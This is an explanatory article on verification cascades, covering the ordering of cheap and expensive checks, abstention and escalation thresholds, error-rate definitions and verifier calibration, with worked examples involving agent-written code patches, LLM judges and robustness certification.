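# Verification cascades: running cheap checks before expensive ones, and abstaining when the verdict is uncertain

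## What is a verification cascade, and what can it decide?

A verification cascade tests an output, such as an AI system's answer, a code patch or a factual claim, using several checks ordered roughly from cheap to expensive. It runs a later check only when the earlier ones are inconclusive, and it can withhold an output if it reaches no verdict. Any check that judges an output is called a verifier, which can be a format rule, a test suite, a trained classifier, a language model acting as judge, or a person.

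Suppose an AI coding agent writes a patch to fix a reported bug. A format check first tests whether the patch applies to the current code and whether the result parses, which takes a fraction of a second. If the check fails, the patch can be rejected, since a patch that does not apply cannot fix anything. Passing the check is almost no evidence that the patch fixes the bug.

The test suite runs next. A failing test shows that the program does the wrong thing on at least one input, provided the test itself is right, but passing every test shows correct behaviour only on the tested inputs. *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (2025) describes a generated patch that invoked the constructor "new String" instead of a local method named "newString". The tests checked only for null values, so the wrong patch passed. Such patches are common, and software engineers call them "plausible"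 or "overfitting". *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) recounts the history of these terms. *SWE-ABS* (2026) introduced stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks drawn from GitHub issues. These tests reject 19.78% of the patches from the top 30 agents that had passed the original tests. In a manual analysis of 100 of the rejected patches, 47% contained logic errors, and 35% handled the main case but overlooked edge conditions.

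A model judge can look for cases that the tests left out. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gave 90 agent-written patches to three Claude 5.5 models, which could read the code and run their own tests. All 90 had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and a later recheck of the labels. Depending on the model and its effort setting, the reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches and rejected between 6% and 20% of the 35 correct ones. However, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks, so some of those acceptances may have been right. A pass from such a judge is fairly weak evidence that a patch is correct.

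The last verdict in this cascade comes from a human reviewer, who can judge what the issue required, a question the tests cannot answer. That verdict is not proof, because people miss things, and they are also slow. The SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks by hand and repaired tests that were too strict in 53 of them. When Shen and colleagues rechecked their sample, they still changed 8 of 60 "wrong" labels to "correct", seven because the test required a detail that the issue never specified, such as the name of a helper function, and one because the test was broken. They also changed 3 of 30 "correct" labels to "wrong".

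### Four outcomes

At each step the cascade can do one of four things with the patch:

- **Release** it, which here means merging it into the code.
- **Reject** it, which means declaring it wrong.
- **Escalate** it, which means sending it undecided to a more expensive verifier.
- **Abstain**, which means ending the process without merging the patch and without declaring it wrong.

Escalation is only ever a temporary outcome. Every patch ends up released, rejected or withheld without a verdict.

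Rejection and abstention both keep the patch out of the code, but they rest on different evidence. A test that fails for a sound reason shows that the patch is wrong. When a judge finds no convincing reason to pass the patch, that shows only that the evidence for it is incomplete.

The difference is clearest with verifiers that can prove a property but cannot disprove it. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) concerns methods that certify a classifier as robust on a given input, meaning that small changes to the input will not alter the classifier's decision. The fastest method runs first, and the input is certified as soon as any method succeeds. A failure does not prove that the classifier is fragile on that input, because the method's mathematical approximation may have been too loose. The input therefore goes on to a tighter, slower method.

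Citation checking is a less mathematical example. *HALLMARK* (2026) studies tools that look for invented references. One tool abstains when it finds no matching record in its databases, because the reference may be invented or may be a real work that the databases lack. A language model in the same study abstains when it does not give a definite answer. Neither kind of abstention shows that the reference is false, so both can go to a person for review.

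### Checking an output or asking for a new one

The patch in the example stays the same from the first check to the last. Many cascades work this way, including the one in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), which checks claims that a language model has written from retrieved documents. Every claim goes to a cheap verifier named Jev, and 29.9% go on, unchanged, to a much more expensive model. A cascade of this kind can sort good outputs from bad ones, but it cannot fix the bad ones.

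The word "cascade" also covers systems that ask a stronger model to answer the question from scratch. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each model in a fixed sequence produces its own answer and a confidence score. The system returns the first answer whose score is high enough. If no answer qualifies, it returns the one with the highest score, so it never abstains in the sense used here. The paper's measure of risk excludes these last-resort answers, although users receive them and some will be wrong.

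*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies a system in which a cheap model answers, a verifier judges the answer, and a stronger model replaces any answer the verifier rejects. The user can still receive a wrong answer that the verifier accepted or a wrong replacement from the stronger model. The paper records these two errors separately, which is useful because a better verifier reduces the accepted errors but does not improve the replacements. The replacements are unchecked unless the system verifies them too.

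### Counting the errors

Suppose a cascade receives 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. It releases 700, rejects 200, and abstains on 100. Of the 700 it releases, 20 are wrong.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 680 | 20 | 700 |
| Rejected | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Abstained | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The same 20 mistakes yield three different error rates, depending on the group to which one compares them.

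| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | share of wrong outputs that the cascade accepts | 20 / 200 | 10% |
| Released-error rate | share of released outputs that are wrong | 20 / 700 | 2.9% |
| System risk | wrong released outputs as a share of all outputs | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |
| False rejection rate | share of correct outputs that the cascade rejects | 50 / 800 | 6.25% |
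| Coverage | share of outputs that receive a verdict | 900 / 1,000 | 90% |

The 70 correct outputs on which the cascade abstained do not count as false rejections. If an operator counted abstentions as rejections, the false rejection rate would appear to be 120 in 800, or 15%.

Names for these quantities vary. A single verifier's false acceptance rate is called the "blind-spot rate" in Rajput and colleagues and "false success" in the code-review experiment. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) use "selective risk" for the released-error rate, P(wrong | released), and "generalized risk" for system risk, P(wrong and released). Multiplying the released-error rate by the share of outputs released gives system risk: 20/700 × 700/1,000 = 2%. The released-error rate and system risk can differ much more than in this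 example. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a stage accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets two of them wrong, so its error rate among accepted answers is 20%, but it contributes only 2% to system risk.

Someone deciding how far to trust a released patch needs the released-error rate, while an operator estimating the damage from the whole stream of patches needs system risk. The false acceptance rate measures how well the cascade catches errors, but the number of errors users meet also depends on how many wrong outputs come in. The strongest reviewer tested by Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 45% of wrong patches. If 16.7% of incoming patches are wrong, 8.8% of the patches it accepts will be wrong. If half of incoming patches are wrong, 32.5% of those it accepts will be wrong, even though its false acceptance rate is the same.

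Reports should give coverage alongside any of these rates, since a cascade that abstains on everything releases no errors. Definitions of coverage also differ. Traub and colleagues count only accepted outputs, which would give 70% in the example, whereas the 90% above also includes rejections, because a rejection is a verdict. System risk is especially easy to lower by releasing fewer outputs. If the operator withheld 350 of the 700 released outputs at random, about 10 wrong ones would remain. System risk would halve to 1%, but the released-error rate would still be 2.9%.

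Measured results show a milder version of this effect. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) compares ordinary step-by-step answering with a method that checks its own answers and abstains on 12.3% of questions. With the second method, wrong answers fell by 4.22 percentage points as a share of all questions, but by only 2.87 points as a share of the questions answered. It also abstained on some questions that the ordinary method got right.

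A fair comparison between two abstention rules holds coverage equal, because a rule can lower its error rate by abstaining more often. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR* (2026) tested a cascade that classifies heart rhythms from a defibrillator's signal against four rival rules, each made to abstain on exactly as many segments as the cascade did. The cascade had the lowest error rate on the remaining segments in all twelve test conditions. Its advantage was modest, as the best rival's error rate was 2.7% to 10.9% higher in relative terms.

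### Scores, thresholds and calibration

Many verifiers return a score instead of a pass or fail. A single threshold turns the score into one of two decisions, and adding a second threshold allows a third. For example, the cascade might accept a patch that scores 0.9 or more, reject one that scores 0.2 or less, and escalate anything in between, a range called the escalation band. The best thresholds depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how many resources the next check needs.

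A system with one threshold often fails to distinguish "not shown to be right" from "shown to be wrong". *Split the Labor* (2026) describes software that adds up weighted evidence for possible labels and emits a label only if the total reaches 1.0. The paper proposes adding a lower threshold for rejecting labels, but the deployed system doesn't have one, so it omits both labels with strong evidence against them and labels with hardly any evidence either way.

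A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being correct only if the verifier's scores are calibrated, which means that 80% of outputs scored 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other score. Calibration is separate from how well the scores rank outputs. Squaring every score would keep the ranking but turn 0.8 into 0.64, so at least one of the two versions must be miscalibrated. Conversely, a verifier that gave all 1,000 outputs in the example a score of 0.8 would be calibrated, since 800 of them are correct, but useless for deciding which to release. A cascade needs scores that separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. If the scores are also calibrated, an operator can read a threshold as a probability. Otherwise, the operator has to measure the error rate above each threshold on outputs with gold labels, which are trusted judgements of correctness obtained independently of the cascade.

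### Origins

The idea of stopping early when the evidence is clear is older than machine learning. According to Armitage's *Sequential Analysis*, the engineers Dodge and Romig devised inspection schemes in 1929 that drew a second sample from a batch of manufactured goods only if the first was equivocal. The general theory dates from the Second World War. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* retells the story of a US Navy captain who objected to comparing two projectiles by a fixed number of firings, say 1,000, when an experienced officer could often see the answer much sooner. The statistician Abraham Wald solved the problem with the sequential probability ratio test. After each observation, the test divides the probability of all the data so far under one hypothesis, H₁, by their probability under the other, H₀. It accepts H₀ if the ratio falls below a lower bound, accepts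 H₁ if it rises above an upper bound, and otherwise takes another observation. For error probabilities α (rejecting a true H₀) and β (accepting a false one), the bounds are approximately β/(1 − α) and (1 − β)/α. With both errors at 5%, sampling continues while the ratio lies between about 0.053 and 19. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equally low or lower error probabilities needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The proof does not directly apply to verification cascades, because Wald's test can keep drawing independent observations of one kind, while a cascade has only a few dissimilar verifiers, often with related weaknesses, and may run out of them before the evidence is clear.

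The name "cascade" and the emphasis on very fast early checks come from computer vision. In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, Viola and Jones (2001) built a face detector that scans an image through small windows, nearly all of which contain no face. Their test images held 507 faces among some 75 million windows. The detector has 38 stages, which together use 6,061 features, each a comparison of brightness between neighbouring rectangles. The first stage uses only one feature. The detector discards a window as soon as it fails a stage, so it computed only about 10 features per window on average and ran roughly 15 times faster than a leading rival. The early stages must almost never discard a face, because no later stage can recover it, but they may pass many windows without one. Viola and Jones tuned a two-feature classifier to pass every face in a validation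 set along with 40% of the non-faces. Even small losses add up over many stages, so if each of the 38 stages passed 99% of the faces that reached it, only 68% would survive to the end.

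## In what order should the checks run?

The order that takes the least work overall depends on both how much work each check takes and how often it rejects an output. Viola and Jones put the stage that takes the least work first. In general, a check that rejects almost nothing is a poor start even if it takes little work, because nearly every output still goes on to the next check.

Suppose that an output must pass every check and that the first rejection ends the process. If each check gives the same verdict whenever it runs, the order affects only the resources used for checking. A patch that fails any check is rejected in every order, and all the checks must run before a patch can be accepted.

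### Checks that must all pass

The classical rule is to divide each check's cost by its probability of rejecting an output, then run the checks in increasing order of that ratio. The ratio is the check's average cost per rejection. The table gives invented figures for four checks on an agent-written patch. In this example, the checks are independent, so each one's rejection rate is the same whatever the others found.

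| Check | Cost per patch | Rejects | Cost per rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format check | $0.001 | 2% | $0.05 |
| Tests | $0.02 | 30% | $0.067 |
| Model judge | $0.05 | 20% | $0.25 |
| Style check | $0.01 | 1% | $1.00 |

In order of price, the style check runs second. Every patch goes through the format check, 98% go on to the style check, 99% of those go on to the tests, and so on. The expected cost per patch is

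0.001 + 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.05 ≈ $0.0642.

In order of cost per rejection, the style check runs last, and the expected cost is

0.001 + 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.01 ≈ $0.0604.

The format check happens to come first in both orders. Without it, the style check would be the cheapest but would still go last. Ordering by rejection rate alone (tests, judge, format, style) would cost about $0.0610.

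The rule saves only 6% here because 54% of patches pass every check, and each of those costs 8.1 cents in any order. For patches that fail a check, it cuts the average cost from 4.4 cents to 3.6 cents, or by 19%, so the order matters more when a cascade rejects more outputs.

To see why the rule works, take two neighbouring checks that cost c₁ and c₂ and reject with probabilities r₁ and r₂. For each patch that reaches the pair, running the first check first costs c₁ + (1 − r₁)c₂ on average, and the opposite order costs c₂ + (1 − r₂)c₁. The first check should therefore go first if

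c₁ + (1 − r₁)c₂ < c₂ + (1 − r₂)c₁,

which simplifies to r₂c₁ < r₁c₂, or c₁/r₁ < c₂/r₂. The swap changes nothing else: earlier checks see the same patches, and a patch gets past the pair with probability (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) either way. So whenever a check stands directly before one with a smaller ratio, swapping them lowers the total cost, and repeated swaps end with the ratios in increasing order. In the example, moving the style check behind the tests saves $0.00274 per patch, and moving it behind the judge saves another $0.00103.

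An operator does not need exact rates to apply the rule. The style check belongs last as long as it rejects fewer than 4% of patches, because its cost per rejection is then higher than the judge's $0.25.

The rule comes from factory inspection. According to Grieshop's *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model* (1972), Price posed the problem in 1959 and proposed comparing every possible sequence, or 3,628,800 sequences for ten tests. Mitten then proved that sorting by the ratio gives the best sequence directly. Ünlüyurt credits the result to a 1972 paper by Butterworth in *Sequential testing problem* (2025), a review of the later literature. Other fields call the same problem "pipelined filter ordering", "selection ordering" and "satisficing search", according to *Max-Throughput for (Conservative) k-of-n Testing* (2011).

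The rule also applies when an output may retake a check. Grieshop describes an extension by Miller, who studied army training in which recruits could repeat a failed course a limited number of times. The ratio becomes the expected cost of all attempts divided by the probability of failing every one. Suppose the test suite in the example is unreliable, so the cascade reruns it once after a failure, and 25% of patches fail both runs. The expected cost rises to 0.02 × 1.3 = $0.026 and the cost per rejection to $0.104, so the tests still run before the judge. In *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar treat the related case of a manufactured item that workers may repair and retest, replacing the rejection probability with the probability that testing ends at that check.

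### When one success settles the matter

Some cascades stop at the first success. The same swap argument applies with "success" in place of "rejection", so the checks should run in increasing order of cost divided by probability of success. Stopping at the first success is safe only if a success can be trusted, because each additional check is another chance to accept a wrong output.

Robustness certification meets that condition because a certificate is a mathematical proof. *Cascading Robustness Verification* tests the idea with two methods. Each certifies an image if it can prove a low enough limit on how far a small change could push the classifier towards a wrong label. The fast method, LP-cert, uses linear approximations. SDP-cert uses semidefinite programming, which is slower but usually gives tighter limits. LP-cert runs first, and SDP-cert runs only on the images left uncertified.

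The experiments used two small networks for recognising handwritten digits, each with 500 hidden units. Grad-NN's training resembled the slow method and LP-NN's resembled the fast one. Each pixel could change by at most ε.

| Network and ε | LP-cert certifies | SDP-cert certifies | Cascade certifies | SDP-cert, minutes per image | Cascade, minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-NN, 0.1 | 42% | 88% | 88% | 329 | 191 |
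| LP-NN, 0.1 | 82% | 88% | 88% | 329 | 59 |
| Grad-NN, 0.25 | 14% | 22% | 36% | 156 | 134 |
| LP-NN, 0.25 | 78% | 22% | 78% | 156 | 34 |

At ε = 0.1, the cascade cut the running time by 42% for one network and 82% for the other. These reductions equal the shares of images that LP-cert certified, because the paper treats LP-cert's running time as negligible. At ε = 0.25 on Grad-NN, the two methods certified entirely different images, so the cascade certified more than either did alone. On LP-NN, SDP-cert took 34 minutes per image and certified no images that LP-cert hadn't already certified.

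The cascade orders its methods by running time instead of by running time per success. LP-cert is so fast that it comes first either way, but the choice matters in a variant that splits SDP-cert into three steps, from loosest to tightest. At ε = 0.1 on Grad-NN, the loosest version took 104 minutes per image and certified 42%, the middle one took 152 minutes and certified 88%, and the full one took 329 minutes and also certified 88%. That is 247, 173 and 374 minutes per success, so the middle version should run first. Running all three from fastest to slowest took 231 minutes per image, which is less than the full version alone but more than the middle version alone. At ε = 0.25, the loosest version certified nothing, and the three steps together took 206 minutes, compared with 156 for the full version alone.

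A faster variant skips steps expected to bring little improvement. Combined with LP-cert, it cut the time at ε = 0.1 by 66% on Grad-NN and by nearly 90% on LP-NN. These two figures are less certain than the others. They match the variant's average time over all images multiplied by the share that LP-cert left uncertified, a calculation that assumes the remaining images take no longer than average. They may well take longer, since they are probably the harder ones.

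Neither of the two rules alone covers a cascade that needs two passes out of three. Ünlüyurt reports that efficient optimal methods exist for such votes. The first check should have one of the two lowest ratios of cost to pass probability and also one of the two lowest ratios of cost to failure probability. With three checks, at least one always qualifies. *Max-Throughput for (Conservative) k-of-n Testing* gives an example with checks that cost 1, 2 and 2 and pass an item with probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3. The lowest-cost check runs first. If the item passes, the second check runs next because it is likelier than the third to give the deciding pass. If the item fails, the third runs next because it is likelier to give the deciding failure. The expected cost is about 3.83, compared with 5 for running all three.

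### Checks that overlap

Both rules assume that the checks are independent, but checks often catch the same errors. When they do, the relevant rejection rate for each check is its rate among outputs that passed the earlier checks.

*More with Less* (2026) uses language models to translate scientific programs. A cheap first stage compiles each translation, runs it and checks the output. A second verifier, based on DeepSeek V4 Flash, then judged 999 translations, including those that had failed the first stage. It accepted none of those failures and rejected another 117 translations that had passed. The most common faults it reported were placeholder code (31 cases), numerical errors (28) and skipped checks (25). If the second verifier judged only translations that had passed the first stage, it would add only those 117 rejections, so its overall rejection rate would overstate how much it adds.

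The best order can change when checks reject many of the same items. Suppose the judge in the patch example rejects 20% of all patches but only 4% of those that pass the tests. After the tests, the judge costs $1.25 per rejection and the style check costs $1.00, so the style check should run before the judge.

The natural fix is to run next whichever check rejects the most surviving outputs per unit of cost. *Approximation Algorithms and LP Relaxations for Scheduling Problems* (2020) describes this greedy method and generalises a proof that its cost is at most four times the minimum. *Sequential Testing with Subadditive Costs* (Harris, Nagarajan and Tan, 2026) notes that no efficient method can guarantee a better factor for the underlying covering problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

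That limit matters little for a cascade with only a few verifiers. Four checks have only 24 possible orders, and an operator can estimate the cost of each order on a sample of outputs that have gone through every check. The sample has to include outputs that an early check rejected, because the cascade's ordinary records contain later checks' verdicts only for outputs that passed the earlier ones.

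Estimating how likely an item is to pass each check is harder than finding the best order from those estimates. In *Larch*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) studied database queries that ask a language model several yes-or-no questions about each document. In one set of queries, a document had to satisfy every question, so the first "no" ended the work on it. They compared each method with the order that would have used the fewest tokens for each document, chosen with the answers already known. On 67,072 patents, asking the questions in a fixed order used 33.2% more tokens than this ideal. Two earlier methods, which estimate each question's average pass rate from a 5% sample, used 32.0% more. Even when given the true averages without using tokens to estimate them, they used 8.6% more, because the question most likely to rule out one patent may be unlikely to rule out another. Larch's best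 version predicts the answers for each document separately and used only 1.7% more.

Sampling can also use more tokens than it saves. On a collection of 973 government reports, the two sampling methods used 31.8% more tokens than the minimum, while the fixed order used 14.0% more. Most documents failed whichever question came first, so a better order could save little.

On product images, one plan first asked the question most likely to fail, regardless of its length. It made only 2.5% more calls than the minimum but used 63.9% more tokens. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the plan ignoring token use. But a rival plan that took token use into account used 83.3% more tokens than the minimum, so ignoring it cannot have been the only problem.

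Rejection rates also change over time, for example when a new version of a coding agent makes different mistakes. *Adaptive Ordering of Pipelined Stream Filters* (Babu, Motwani and colleagues, 2004) presents a greedy algorithm that reorders the filters on a data stream as conditions change.

### Shared costs, fixed sequences and limited capacity

The simple rule counts the resources each check needs separately, but checks often share setup. The tests and the judge may both need a working copy of the program with all its dependencies installed, and that copy only has to be set up for whichever runs first.

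Harris and colleagues show how badly a greedy method can do in such cases, even when it can choose groups of checks as well as single ones. Suppose 100 checks cost $1 each when run separately, but a batch of any size never costs more than $10. The first check rejects a quarter of outputs, the second an eighth, the third a sixteenth, and so on. At every step, the next single check has the lowest cost per rejection, so the greedy method runs them one by one. At least half of all outputs pass every check and cost $100 each, so the average cost is at least $50 per output, compared with $10 for running all the checks in one batch.

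To fix this, they consider stopping the greedy sequence at every possible point and running all the remaining checks together, then pick the cheapest of the resulting plans. If the software can solve the smaller optimisation problems exactly, the plan costs at most five times the minimum. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard even with a single fixed set-up charge per batch, although earlier methods can get as close to it as desired. Harris and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation for some more general ways of sharing costs.

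Other checks have a required sequence, as when code must compile before its tests can run. A check that rejects few patches for its cost may then belong early because a better check depends on it. Suppose the style tool in the patch example also compiles the code, so the tests cannot run without it. Together, the two cost 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 = $0.0298 and reject 30.7% of the patches that reach them, or $0.097 per rejection. The best order under this constraint runs the pair after the format check and before the judge. This is the same as the earlier order by price and costs $0.0642 per patch. Ünlüyurt reports that an efficient exact method exists when each check has at most one direct prerequisite, but that the problem is NP-complete with arbitrary prerequisites.

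When each check runs on its own machine, capacity can matter more than the resources each check uses, and a single order may not be best. In another example from *Max-Throughput for (Conservative) k-of-n Testing*, one check can handle one item per unit of time and passes half of them, while another can handle two and passes a quarter. Running the faster check first for every item processes two items per unit of time and leaves the slower machine idle half the time. Sending a quarter of the items to the slower check first keeps both machines busy and raises throughput to about 2.29 items per unit of time.

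### Wrongful rejections

The ratio counts every rejection as a gain, whether or not the output was wrong. Suppose an operator adds a check to the patch cascade that costs $0.001 and rejects half of all patches at random. It would run first because it costs only $0.002 per rejection, and the expected cost per patch would fall from $0.0604 to $0.0312. But the cascade would reject half of the correct patches it used to release.

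Reordering the checks cannot fix this, because a patch must pass all of them, including the bad one, to be released. The operator has to decide whether the bad check belongs in the cascade, and cost per submitted patch is a poor guide to that decision. Miller's measure for army training, the expected cost per successful trainee, is somewhat better. The equivalent for patches is the expected cost per released patch, which rises from 11.1 to 11.5 cents when the random check is added. However, this measure still counts a wrong patch that passes as a success.

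Ünlüyurt's review describes three ways to account for imperfect tests: assign a penalty to each wrong verdict, limit the probability of a wrong verdict, or fix the budget and maximise the probability of a correct verdict. All three require estimates of how often each check rejects correct outputs and how often it accepts wrong ones. An operator can get these estimates only by comparing each check's verdicts with gold labels.

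## When is a cheap check's verdict enough?

A cheap check's verdict is enough when the average loss from acting on it is smaller than the cost of running a better check. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to derive the two thresholds of the escalation band.

### Deriving the thresholds

The model has a cheap verifier, which gives each output a score w between 0 and 1, and an expensive verifier, whose verdict counts as the truth. The cheap score is calibrated, so an output with score w is correct with probability w. The expensive check costs 1 unit. In the same units, accepting a wrong output costs a, and rejecting a correct one costs b. The three actions then have these expected costs:

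- Accept: a(1 − w), because the output is wrong with probability 1 − w.
- Reject: bw, because the output is correct with probability w.
- Escalate: 1, whatever the score.

The best policy takes the action with the lowest expected loss at each score. Escalating has a lower expected loss than rejecting when w is above 1/b, the rejection threshold, and a lower expected loss than accepting when w is below 1 − 1/a, the acceptance threshold.

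Suppose a human review of a patch costs $2, merging a wrong patch costs $40 on average, and discarding a correct one costs $10. Dividing the two error costs by the cost of the review gives a = 20 and b = 5, so the thresholds are 1/5 = 0.20 and 1 − 1/20 = 0.95.

| Score w | Accept: 20(1 − w) | Reject: 5w | Escalate | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18 | 0.5 | 1 | Reject |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.5 | 1 | Escalate |
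| 0.90 | 2 | 4.5 | 1 | Escalate |
| 0.97 | 0.6 | 4.85 | 1 | Accept |

If no reviewer were available, the cascade would accept any patch scoring above 0.80, the point where accepting and rejecting have the same expected loss. When a reviewer is available, the cascade sends patches scoring between 0.80 and 0.95 to review, even though most of them are correct, because accepting the rare wrong one does so much harm.

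The escalation band narrows as the review becomes more expensive. In this example, the two thresholds meet at 0.80 when a review costs $8. In general, accepting and rejecting cost the same at w = a/(a + b), where each costs ab/(a + b) on average. This is the highest average cost of deciding without the expensive check, provided we choose the cheaper of the two actions. Escalation can save money only if this maximum exceeds 1, or equivalently if 1/a + 1/b < 1. When the sum equals 1, the band shrinks to a single score at which all three actions cost the same. When the sum is larger, the expensive check is never worth its price.

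Kiyani and colleagues put penalties on error rates rather than on individual mistakes. Dividing the penalty on false acceptances by the share of outputs that are wrong gives a, and dividing the penalty on false rejections by the share that are correct gives b. If 20% of outputs are wrong, a penalty of 4 on each rate gives the same a = 20 and b = 5. If half are wrong, the same penalties give a = b = 8, and the thresholds move to 0.125 and 0.875. An operator who knows the penalty for each individual mistake can set a and b directly, and the thresholds then don't change when the share of wrong outputs does.

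The assumption that the expensive verifier is always right matters more for low scores than for high ones. Suppose the reviewer accepts 10% of wrong patches, whatever their score. Escalating then costs 1 + 2(1 − w). The acceptance threshold falls only from 0.95 to 0.944, but the rejection threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.43, because sending a probably wrong patch to review now risks merging it.

### Calibration and sharpness

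Calibration alone does not save money. A verifier that scores every patch 0.8, the average success rate, is calibrated, but with these thresholds it would send every patch to the expensive check.

Compare a second verifier that gives 70% of patches a score of 0.99, 20% a score of 0.5 and 10% a score of 0.07. It can be calibrated too, and its average score is also 0.8. But it escalates only the middle 20%, and the expected cost per patch is

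0.7 × 20 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.07 = 0.375,

or 75 cents instead of $2. Kiyani and colleagues call this second property sharpness, meaning how often the scores fall near 0 or 1. They measured it as the average distance from 0.5 on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. It was 0.467 on easy problems, 0.448 on medium ones and 0.358 on hard ones, where 0.5 is the maximum. On the easy problems, their online algorithm, which adjusts both thresholds as expensive verdicts come in, came close to the accuracy of checking everything with only a fraction of the expensive checks. On the hard problems, each gain in accuracy took a roughly proportional increase in expensive checks.

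But sharpness is no use without calibration. A verifier that gave every output a score of 1 would have maximum sharpness and accept every error. Jev, the cheap verifier in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, has a milder form of this problem. The evidence supported 29% of the claims that Jev scored at about 0.05. With b = 5, the expected loss from rejecting such a claim would seem to be 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 but would really be 5 × 0.29 = 1.45, which is more than the loss from escalating it.

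Operators can try to correct the scores on labelled data, but the correction may not carry over to new outputs. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested Jev with GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive OpenAI model, as the second judge. They tried temperature scaling, which uses a single fitted factor to make all scores more extreme or all less extreme. They measured its effect on held-out data using log loss, a penalty for giving the right label a low probability. Scaling improved Jev's log loss from 0.496 to 0.304 on HaluEval, where the judge checks answers against evidence. It worsened the log loss on two benchmarks that ask which of two responses is better, from 0.192 to 0.216 on RewardBench and from 0.449 to 0.475 on JudgeBench, whose pairs are judged on objective correctness. The fits for those two benchmarks used only 64 and 32 labelled pairs, respectively.

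Scores can also be nearly useless despite a low average calibration error. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared two confidence signals on 842 questions answered by small Qwen2.5 models. The models' stated confidence, after calibration, had an average error of 0.033. Agreement among ten sampled answers had a higher error, 0.068, but twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032), meaning that the success rates of high-scoring and low-scoring answers differed more from the overall rate. Only 28% of the answers were correct, and the calibrated stated confidence mostly stayed near that figure. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, it never exceeded 0.50, so a cascade with an acceptance threshold of 0.95 would have accepted none of those answers.

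### Ranking claims and ranking mistakes

Researchers often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a score separates correct outputs from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

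Escalation depends on a different AUROC, the probability that the verifier is more confident in a verdict it got right than in one it got wrong. For a true-or-false verdict, the confidence is the larger of w and 1 − w. The two AUROCs can differ widely. Suppose a verifier checks ten true claims and ten false ones. It gives a score of 0.8 to eight of the true claims and two of the false ones, and 0.2 to the rest. These scores are calibrated, and they separate true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.80. But all 20 verdicts have a confidence of 0.8, so confidence doesn't distinguish the four mistakes from the 16 correct verdicts, and the AUROC for finding mistakes is 0.5.

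On the 495 claims in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Jev's probabilities separated supported from unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.868, but its confidence separated correct verdicts from mistakes with an AUROC of only 0.722. Using confidence to choose which claims to escalate therefore helped only a little. At six escalation rates, sending the claims with the lowest confidence to the stronger model gave accuracy 0.65 to 2.51 points higher than sending the same number at random, and only one of the six gains fell outside the range that random choice produced. Li and colleagues found a clearer advantage on 4,850 items, where escalating by confidence gave 90.2% accuracy and random escalation at the same cost gave 89.0%.

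How well Jev's confidence separates its correct verdicts from its mistakes depends on the task. Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.875 on RewardBench, 0.827 on HaluEval and 0.745 on JudgeBench. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, the error rate was 7.9% on pairs in which the wrong answer was written more elaborately, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was. On 200 general responses with no reference text, the AUROC was 0.498, and Jev's average confidence was 0.91 although only 53.5% of its verdicts were right. No confidence threshold could reliably separate the right verdicts from the wrong ones there, and escalating to GPT-5.4 would hardly have helped, since it was right on 56%.

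### Signals that can serve as a margin

The margin is how far a score lies from the point where the decision would change. Several quantities can serve as the margin, and they require different numbers of model calls. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a stated confidence or a token probability takes one call, while agreement between runs takes one call per sample.

| Signal | What it measures | What it requires |
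|---|---|---|
| Distance from a threshold | How far the score is from the nearest threshold | A score |
| Gap between the two best candidates | The best candidate's score minus the runner-up's | A score for each candidate |
| Variation over repeated runs | How often the answer or verdict changes | Several runs |
| Token probability | The probability of "yes" as the next word, relative to "no" | Access to the model's probabilities |
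| Stated confidence | A number or phrase that the model writes | One extra question |

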